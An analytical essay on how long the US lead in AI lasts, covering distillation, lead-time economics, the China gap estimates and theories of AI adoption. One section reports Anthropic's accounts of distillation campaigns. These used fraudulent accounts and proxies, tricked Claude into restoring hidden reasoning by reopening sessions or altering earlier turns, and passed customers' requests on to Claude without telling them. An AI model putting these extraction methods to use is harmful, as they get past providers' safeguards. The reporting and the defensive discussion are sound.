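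Much of the recent progress in AI comes from improvements that rivals can quickly repeat. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT who studies AI policy, explains in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* that companies now improve a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it or letting it reason for longer. They can release a new variant every week or two without training a model from scratch. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5 within a week, and many people on social media called it a cut-price Opus. There is no suggestion that Z.AI copied from Opus, and the two models must have been in development at the same time. Still, if both firms know how to make this sort of improvement, the leader can't count on it to stay ahead.

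### Weights, insights and product plans

Some secrets lose their value much sooner than others. Product plans, such as release dates, prices and new features, lose most of theirs on launch day. Laboratories release models so often that a stolen plan is useful only briefly, so the argument that fast progress makes stolen secrets obsolete holds almost perfectly for these plans.

Stolen weights stay useful for longer. In a race between countries, they are useful until the thief's own models catch up, and for causing harm they may be useful indefinitely. They are of little use as a guide to building other models. Banerjee notes that a stolen file reveals the model's design but little about how the owner trained it, unless the owner trained the model on internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about its training. One reader of the post doubted that this would work.

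An algorithmic insight keeps its value until rivals work it out, someone publishes it or a better method replaces it. It can gain value as the frontier advances. A trick that halves training compute saves $250 million on a run that would have cost $500 million, and $500 million on a later run that would have cost $1 billion.

Anthropic was moving about as fast as any laboratory, but it still acted as though its insights would keep their value, and it didn't rely on speed alone to protect them. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Its co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the same reason, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A company can have other motives for keeping its data private, and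 nobody outside can check how much the redacted material would have helped a rival.

### Lead time in ordinary industry

Companies faced this choice long before AI. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked American research managers how their firms profited from inventions that others might copy. Patents mattered a great deal to drug makers, but managers in most industries relied mainly on other methods, including being first, getting better at production through practice, good sales and service, and secrecy.

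Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) built on that survey in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, using 1994 responses from managers at 1,478 industrial laboratories about what share of their recent innovations each method had effectively protected. The managers rated secrecy and lead time most effective overall, and patents were the least emphasised method in most industries. Makers of computers and communications equipment named lead time as the key method for protecting products, while semiconductor firms emphasised both lead time and secrecy. For new manufacturing processes, firms commonly ranked secrecy first.

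The difference between products and processes applies quite well to AI. The model a laboratory sells is a product that customers and rivals can examine from the day it goes on sale, so being early is the natural protection. The training method is a process, and the managers' experience suggests keeping it secret. Cohen and colleagues also found that firms that relied on lead time tended to rely on their strength in sales, service and manufacturing too. A head start seems to have been most useful to firms that could quickly make and sell a lot.

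In the surveys, managers reported what share of innovations a method protected, but not how valuable the innovations were, so secrecy could protect only one invention in ten and still protect the only one that matters. The managers were also thinking mainly of commercial rivals, who usually don't have a spy agency's resources.

In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals usually learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and that the details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. They learned through suppliers, customers, employees who changed jobs, conversations between engineers, and taking products apart. Leaks that slow would arrive too late to be much use to a rival seven months behind, because it would already have caught up with that advance by itself. A laboratory therefore needs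 to keep an insight secret only until its rivals find it themselves, which may take just a few months.

Economists have also asked whether easy copying makes a leader work harder. In a 2001 model by Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers, two firms compete to get ahead of each other one innovation at a time. A firm far in front has little reason to hurry, but firms that are level have a strong reason to, because whichever innovates next escapes the competition. A little imitation therefore speeds up innovation overall by bringing firms level more often, but a lot of it slows innovation because nobody keeps an advantage long enough to earn back its cost.

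Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit built a related model in 2012 in which the strength of protection can vary with the size of the lead. They found that the best policy gives stronger protection to firms that are further ahead, even though this makes it harder for others to catch up. The prospect of stronger protection also motivates firms with a small lead to work harder to extend it.

Neither model settles the AI dispute. In both, the measure of a policy is its effect on the whole economy, so imitation that raises total growth is a success even if it wipes out the leader's lead. A government trying to stay ahead of China would disagree. The incentive that imitation provides may also be unnecessary here, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete closely and would probably hurry even if no Chinese laboratory could copy them. Both models do imply that very easy copying discourages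 investment, which matters when a training run costs half a billion dollars.

### Why copied weapons didn't work and copied weights might

The best historical support for the obsolescence argument comes from weapons. In a 2019 article, the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli asked why China hadn't caught up with American military technology despite extensive cyber espionage. They argued that modern weapons have become so complex that the design is only a small part of what a country needs to make one. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought, within a few years because the necessary skills and industries were widely available. China had a much harder time trying to rival the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its own fighter, the J-20, relied for years on Russian engines because Chinese industry struggled to make a good enough one.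 Hackers couldn't download much of the necessary knowledge, because it lay in the skills and experience of people who had spent their careers making such things.

A thief can run stolen model weights as they are, so this obstacle mostly disappears. Nevo regards everything other than producing the weights as a minor difficulty. The weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in 2023. The breach was not serious, since Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway, but outsiders were soon running and modifying it.

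## How long does a lead in AI last, and how much of the follower's speed comes from the leader?

Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind the best American ones, even though no Chinese laboratory is publicly known to have stolen an American frontier model's weights. Chinese companies have excellent researchers and ideas of their own, but they also learn a lot from the American companies ahead of them. If the leader's progress also speeds up the follower, moving faster gains the leader less than it seems to.

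### How Epoch AI gets to seven months

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Over that period, Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch's researchers combine results from many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A Chinese model's gap is the time since an American model first scored as high.

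American scores rose by about 1.5 points a month between those two models. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, with a margin of error from 141.0 to 147.2. That range covers about four months of American progress, so the estimated gap for any one model could easily be off by two months in either direction. The average gap over many models is more reliable.

The length of a lead also depends on the starting date. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 reasoning model that scored within two points of o3. Alibaba was about seven months behind counting from the announcement, but only a little over three from the release.

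Measuring the lead by release dates also leaves out models that American laboratories have built but not yet released. A writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, would therefore raise the lead from seven months to nine, since Chinese laboratories tend to rush their own models out. This is a personal estimate, and outsiders have little to check it against.

### Why other estimates differ

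David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has given two different estimates of the American lead. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* quotes him as saying "maybe three to six months". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives his estimate as six to nine months, from which he concluded that "every month counts". Banerjee's post on stealing weights supposed that open-weight models might be only a couple of months behind.

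Government testers' estimates are closer to Epoch's. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cites a joint American and British assessment that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about six months behind in cyber capabilities, though Moonshot claims the model is comparable to Anthropic's Claude Fable.

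Much of the disagreement about how long a lead lasts comes from measuring it at different times. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world shortly after its release in July 2026, on a table kept by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, as Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reported, because American firms had released several better models. A follower is closest to the leader on the day it releases a model, which is also when headlines usually appear, and it falls further behind until its next release. If a laboratory is five months behind on release day and releases a model every three months, it will be up to eight months behind just before the next one.

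The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. In November Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* explains that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. So part of the change in the gap since the summer came from the new method, although the American models had also improved a great deal.

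Other people measure the gap in scores instead of months, but a small difference in scores can represent months of progress. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. On Epoch's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released within two weeks of each other, scored 152.0 and 144.6. That difference of about 5 percent represents about five months of progress at the American pace.

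The gap between America and China also differs slightly from the gap between closed and open-weight models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps its strongest models closed. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier in September.

None of these measurements puts China ahead. Zilan Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models trailing, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up or even winning. Most of the evidence fits a gap of six or seven months, give or take two.

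### How a follower drafts

ChinaTalk says Chinese laboratories are "drafting", a racing term for riding close behind another cyclist to meet less wind and keep up with much less effort. It uses this term because the usual word, "distillation", covers only one of the ways they benefit from following.

Followers most commonly learn from the leader by reading what it publishes. Papers and blog posts describe promising techniques, and sometimes an outline is enough. Anson Ho gives an example from biology in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2 had built a program that scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold's 90. The team's program probably took about half as much computing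 to train.

A follower also gains from knowing that a method works. Laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, many of which fail, so it helps to know where to look. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other laboratories had their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute to train its reasoning model, R1, as OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a rough guess. The leader's example can even determine what a follower works on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites an unnamed source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be making self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

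Ideas also spread when people change jobs and talk to each other. This probably helps China less than it might. Ho notes that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. But the flow of AI talent into the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, according to The Next Web, so more of the next generation may stay in China.

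Waiting makes data cheaper too. Laboratories buy specialised datasets and "environments", which are simulated tasks that a model practises on while software scores its attempts. American firms pay a premium for the newest ones, but suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later for much less. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical laboratories waits, pays a tenth of the price for the same training, and can spend the savings on something else.

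Adversarial distillation is the most contentious of these channels. Distillation is a normal technique that companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. It becomes adversarial when a laboratory does it to a rival's model without permission. The laboratory can choose the prompts it sends to that model, so it can target a particular skill, such as programming.

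Distillation is valuable because it replaces some of the most expensive training. American firms now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from its successes. A follower can skip some of that trial and error by training on the answers of a model that has already done it.

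### Can a laboratory with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Ho argues that a more efficient technique can make up for a large gap in compute spending only if it helps the poorer laboratory much more than the richer one. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.AI, combined. If both sides became twice as efficient, that ratio would stay the same.

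Inventing better methods does not give followers an advantage over the leader. Poorer laboratories have a strong reason to be efficient, and DeepSeek has come up with important ideas. But testing ideas takes compute, so richer laboratories can run more experiments, and OpenAI and Google developed most of the biggest innovations. Some methods also help more at larger scale, which favours whoever has more chips.

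Copying other people's methods explains the followers' speed a little better. But American laboratories can also copy Chinese ones, and can do so easily when the Chinese models are open. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need a training run of perhaps three months to use it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Z.AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of research.

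That leaves distillation, which Ho finds the most convincing. The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own R1 model into versions of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their scores on AIME (a difficult school mathematics competition), MATH (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). Size is the number of parameters, in billions, that the model uses at a time.

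| Model | Size (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students did very well on MATH at almost any size. On the harder AIME and GPQA, scores dropped more at smaller sizes, and the smallest students got about half the teacher's score or less. Ho calculates that distillation cut the compute needed for the first round of training at least a hundredfold for MATH but only several-fold for GPQA. Benchmark scores may overstate how good distilled models are, because these models tend to do worse outside the areas their developers aimed at.

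DeepSeek was also distilling its own model, so it could see all of R1's reasoning, whereas a laboratory distilling a rival's model can see only what the rival reveals.

Ho's other evidence, which Ho acknowledges is patchy, suggests that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by several times. That would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it. Ho therefore doubts that compute-poor laboratories can match the frontier, but doesn't rule it out if there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning models.

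### What the lead would be without distillation

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates, partly from the DeepSeek-R1 experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk, which reports these estimates, calls them the best work so far.

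A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so 13 months works out to about 3.25 months per doubling. The 6.5 months that distillation saves are therefore worth two doublings, or four times the compute. Distillation lets a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute perform as if it had a quarter.

The 13-month figure is plausible. Effective compute at the frontier grows about fifteenfold a year, so a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute should be a little over a year behind. The remaining gap of 6.5 months is also close to the seven months that Epoch measures. The fourfold gain matches Ho's "several times", but both estimates rely on the same DeepSeek experiments, so the match is weaker support than it seems.

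Another way to estimate the value of drafting is to subtract the measured gap from the one that compute predicts. The result is sensitive to both numbers. If the compute advantage is ten times rather than 16, the predicted lead is about 11 months, and a measured gap of seven months leaves only about four for drafting. If the advantage is 16 times but the true lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk's writer suspects, the result is also about four months. Four months is equivalent to a little more than a doubling of compute.

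ChinaTalk's writer thinks drafting is worth somewhat more than IFP's figure of 6.5 months, because that figure leaves out cheaper data, theft and overheard research ideas. The writer estimates that China would lag by 13 to 14 months without any drafting. Hindustan Times puts the current gap at three to six months and reports an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington that it could almost double without distillation, which is a similar ratio to ChinaTalk's but from a smaller current gap.

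Several people who work on models or study Chinese AI think the effect is smaller. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that a frontier model's outputs are a very efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee on China, called the distillation campaigns serious but said they can improve a model only to a limited extent.

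Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, explains why the benefit of distillation may be shrinking. Developers use distilled examples mostly in the stage of training when a model learns to imitate good worked answers. They then go through a long process of generating and filtering more examples, followed by heavy reinforcement learning, and this later work now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher, and teams that build fully open models have often had more success with a smaller one.

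Lambert works on open models and may be inclined to defend them, but the argument about stages is specific and fits how laboratories now spend their compute. It also implies that IFP's estimate of two doublings is probably too high for the newest models, since DeepSeek ran the R1 experiments before reinforcement learning had grown so much. The estimate could still hold if followers have become better at extracting what they need.

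### What the detected campaigns amount to

Followers have tried hard to learn from leaders' models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, which concentrated on programming. In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had gathered another 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

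The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

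That makes about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. At its peak Alibaba's campaign produced almost 3 million exchanges a day.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through proxy services called "transfer stations", which open accounts with false identities and stolen payment details. Some of these services also save and sell their customers' conversations with Claude, and the Chinese company SenseTime used transcripts it had bought this way. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

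The most valuable material is a model's reasoning, which it writes before answering. Anthropic hides most of this and returns a coded reference in its place. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Both companies also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the answers. One affected user, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage and thought the model was Kimi.

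These findings come from Anthropic, which has an interest in them because it wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation. The Associated Press reports that China denies the general accusation. But Anthropic gives considerable detail, and Hindustan Times notes that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

The number of exchanges is a better measure of effort than of benefit. DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 800,000 examples, and Lambert puts the usual dataset for this stage at around a million prompts. Alibaba collected more than a hundred times that. Many exchanges had other purposes. Z.AI used most of its 3.4 million to clean up data it already had, and others used Claude to grade answers or write training tasks. Lambert judged the impact of those three campaigns very mixed in Interconnects' *How much does distillation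 really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written after the February disclosure. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments distillation gave a significant boost with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected.

### What countermeasures have achieved

Anthropic responded with several defences. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training. Newer models stop new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of tricking Claude into revealing its reasoning. Other software looks for and blocks extraction attempts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic now charges customers even for requests it blocks, so failed attempts cost money.

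In October Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90 to 99 percent less reasoning than before and that fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand was blocked, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Hindustan Times reports that these defences may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI asked its own testers to recover hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent, according to ChinaTalk.

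A 99 percent cut may still leave a follower with a lot of data. If it applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 1.5 million would remain, more than the usual dataset of a million prompts. The comparison is rough, because a single programming task can take many exchanges and not every exchange yields usable reasoning. Still, a cut of that size should do more to stop repeated, large-scale harvesting than to keep a follower from getting its first good dataset.

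Distillers blocked from one model can switch to another. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's leading model, which they thought had weaker defences. One company's precautions therefore protect America's lead only if the others take similar ones.

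Followers can still learn from a model whose reasoning is hidden. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the code and the commands it runs. A follower can train on those and check the results by running tests. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a second model rebuilt plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures.

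It is too early to tell whether the crackdown on distillation has widened the gap. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the open-weight lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. But Washington had just tightened its rules on renting chips abroad, and Z.AI was reportedly delaying releases because it had lost access to chips. All of this happened within a few weeks, so nobody can say how much of any delay comes from the crackdown.

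ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a partial test of how much distillation helps followers. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff to stop distilling other companies' models, and acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. Zhang may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, but he thought distillation made a real difference, and his company had plenty to lose by giving it up.

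### How far a faster leader pulls the follower along

By IFP's figures, distillation lets the follower erase about half of the lead that American compute should produce, or about a third on the more sceptical reading. Either way, the effect is substantial but leaves the leader with an advantage, and its size depends on where the leader's speed comes from.

A leader keeps most of the speed it gains from extra chips. If American laboratories doubled their compute advantage from 16 times to 32 while distillation remained worth two doublings, their net advantage would grow from two doublings to three, and their lead from 6.5 months to almost ten. Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production limit China's compute. Tang Jie of Z.AI has said that the gap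 may be widening.

Speed that comes from better methods leaks to followers more easily, and it can even shorten the lead. If the follower always has a quarter of the leader's effective compute, it is two doublings behind. Two doublings take 6.5 months at the current rate, but only about three if the whole field moves twice as fast. The leader would be just as far ahead in capability, but the follower would reach the leader's current level in half the time. The UK institute found that the open-weight lag shrank while the frontier was speeding up, which fits this pattern, although better distillation would explain it equally well.

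Each public release also gives followers a better model to learn from. Chinese equivalents of new American models arrive about four to six months later, according to AI Under Heaven. Followers can't learn from a model that a laboratory uses only internally, so a leader that holds back its strongest models speeds followers up less, but it also loses sales. Lambert notes that Fable 5 came out too late to influence Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 much, but it could help the models after them.

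Two Chinese founders see a limit to how far a follower can get by relying on the leader's work. Zhang told staff that distillation would "at best, allow us to continually close the gap". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. Some Chinese researchers also worry that laboratories that relied on distillation might be unprepared if AI begins to build its own successors, because that may require sophisticated infrastructure that a laboratory has to develop for itself.

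## Does wide adoption keep a country ahead?

A strategy of speed depends on adopting AI quickly as well as inventing it, and adoption is harder for a follower to copy. A Chinese laboratory can train a model on Claude's answers, but Chinese hospitals and shipyards would still have to learn to use the model. Some scholars think adoption decides which country ends up ahead.

### Jeffrey Ding's theory

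In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country pulls ahead by spreading new technologies widely through its economy, rather than by dominating the new industries of its day, as the usual account holds. Germany had the star chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy because American firms spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate the book with Ding in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

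Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. They keep improving, nearly every industry can use them, and they make other inventions more useful. Firms need years to adapt to them, so the gains in productivity may come decades after the invention. This work takes many ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant scientists. Ding therefore puts most weight on schools and training that give more people the relevant skills. A country that trains such people gets the technology into more industries sooner, and its productivity then grows faster for years, even if the technology was invented elsewhere.

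Ding uses Japan as a test case. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, so on the usual account Japan should have overtaken the United States. In the early 1990s its economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's, and its output per person reached about 85 percent. But computers spread more widely and quickly through American firms than through Japanese ones. Though the economist Robert Solow could not see the effect of computers in the productivity statistics in 1987, the United States widened its lead in the productivity boom of the 1990s.

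David Kang, one of the reviewers, doubts that Japan's failure needs this explanation. He says that a country with a third of America's population could hardly have matched its economy, and that Japanese governments then avoided reform for three decades. The population figure is wrong. As Ding replies, Japan had about half as many people as the United States. Kang's point about reform is harder to dismiss, because thirty years of slow growth can have many causes.

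Kang also argues that China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match its total output. Ding measures power by both economic size and efficiency, partly because a state with a huge population has to spend more on welfare and policing. On that measure, China is further behind America than Japan was at its peak. China's economy is about 65 percent the size of America's, and it is further behind in productivity.

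Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, complains that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can make a good guess by counting how many different fields' patents mention a technology. Drezner also complains that a lag of decades makes the theory no use to politicians, who would have to act long before they saw any effect. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception to the lag, since it replaces workers quickly and may speed up its own spread, and much of the disagreement about AI and national power depends on the answer.

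### China's "diffusion deficit"

Ding applies the theory to China by comparing its ability to make inventions that are new to the world with its ability to spread inventions through the economy (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, 2024). A country that is much better at the first than the second has a "diffusion deficit", and anyone who judges it by its inventions will overrate it. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), Ding argues that assessments of China's rise should give more weight to the second ability. China looks strong on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but it trails the United States in training software engineers, in companies' use of new technology and in absorbing information technology generally. Ding concludes that the United States is better placed to win the contest to spread AI.

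Chinese factories fit this picture less well. Atkinson (2024) reports in *How Innovative Is China in the Robotics Industry?* that China accounted for 52 percent of the world's robot installations in 2022. China may be slow to adopt office software but quick to adopt machines, in which case its ranking for overall ability to adopt technology depends on how much weight each gets.

Based on his theory, Ding thinks officials in Washington are too focused on stopping the newest inventions from leaking to China. He thinks they should instead train more engineers and keep admitting Chinese students, who add to America's pool of AI talent. But the theory is about economic power over decades, so it is less useful for deciding whether to let a rival get a dangerous model this year.

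### Anthropic's four fronts

Anthropic ranks the two halves the other way round. Its policy paper, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), divides the competition between the United States and China into four fronts:

- Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: which countries integrate AI best across business and government.
- Global distribution: which countries supply the chips and models that the world economy runs on.
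- Resilience: which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval.

Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects new capabilities to cause the biggest changes in the balance of power, and because it thinks better models also win more customers at home and abroad. It adds that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Its best example of quick use is defensive, with Firefox using its access to Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

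Firefox's team could move that fast because only a small group of engineers had to change how they worked. An army's hackers or a spy agency could adopt AI quickly for the same reason. But raising a country's productivity means changing how millions of people work, which is the process Ding describes. So Anthropic's ranking is more convincing for cyber operations and weapons than for economic strength, unless AI agents become so capable that firms hardly have to reorganise to use them.

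Anthropic warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply around the world. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, agrees that breakthroughs in models are hugely important but argues that they don't lead to widespread use on their own. Chen points out that Tesla had perhaps the world's best self-driving system but still needed years of work in its factories and with suppliers before it could mass-produce competitive electric cars.

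### Who uses AI the most

Americans invent more of the best AI than anyone else but are not its heaviest users. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in each country who use generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* lists the leading countries for the second quarter of 2026, and *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the American figure.

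| Rank | Economy | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| 2 | Singapore | 64.3% |
| 3 | Ireland | 49.9% |
| 4 | France | 49.6% |
| 5 | Norway | 49.4% |
| 12 | South Korea | 40.6% |
| 21 | United States | 33.0% |
| – | World | 18.8% |

In the first quarter, 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, and the country climbed from 24th to 21st in the rankings, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). A high rank doesn't make a small country like the United Arab Emirates an AI power, because a third of working-age Americans is roughly 70 million people, several times the population of the Emirates.

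Microsoft's series is a poor guide to China. The company starts from anonymised data on the use of its own products and adjusts for factors such as its share of devices in each country. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is limited. *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, from the Finnish technology site ETN, adds that Microsoft hasn't yet counted some newer AI services, and that including them in the next report should raise China's figure in particular. Until then, the ranking can't show whether people in China or the United States use AI more.

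Businesses matter more than individuals for Ding's theory, and official American figures show them adopting AI steadily. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the Census Bureau's regular business survey, in which the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Use was higher among larger firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six surveys and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier, lower figures aren't comparable.

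Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. The Census Bureau asks only about the previous two weeks and gives a five-person shop the same weight as a bank, which lowers its figure.

Yotzov and colleagues also found that the use was shallow. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three. These results would fit Ding's long lag, but at this stage they would also fit a technology that was going to disappoint. The executives answered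 before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

Ireland, third in the world for AI use, has a similar weakness. Goron reports that 63 percent of Irish workers use AI at work, but only 40 percent of those surveyed thought they had received enough training or guidance. In Ding's terms, Irish workers have adopted the tool faster than the country has built the skills.

### China's AI Plus plan

China has made adoption a national target. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued a guideline called "AI Plus", which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices should pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China is supposed to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy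 and intelligent society" by 2035.

It isn't clear what these percentages refer to. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* found no guidance on how officials will measure penetration. Victor Seow, reviewing Ding's work, asks more generally who decides what counts as successful uptake. A local official who has to reach 70 percent has good reason to choose a generous definition. It might count both a phone with a chatbot installed and a steelworks that has rebuilt its production line around AI.

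The plans for factories are more specific. In December 2025 eight ministries set targets for particular production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia interview, Chen describes how China is supposed to meet such targets. Beijing sets the direction, local governments invest alongside private money, and big manufacturers such as the carmaker BYD agree to try the results. Several Chinese makers of humanoid robots have already built more than 1,000 each. Robotics is still hard because robots' hands are clumsy and models trained on text are bad at judging distance and movement. If engineers solve those problems, Chen expects that robots could follow the same path as solar panels and electric cars, with falling prices, too many factories and a surge of exports.

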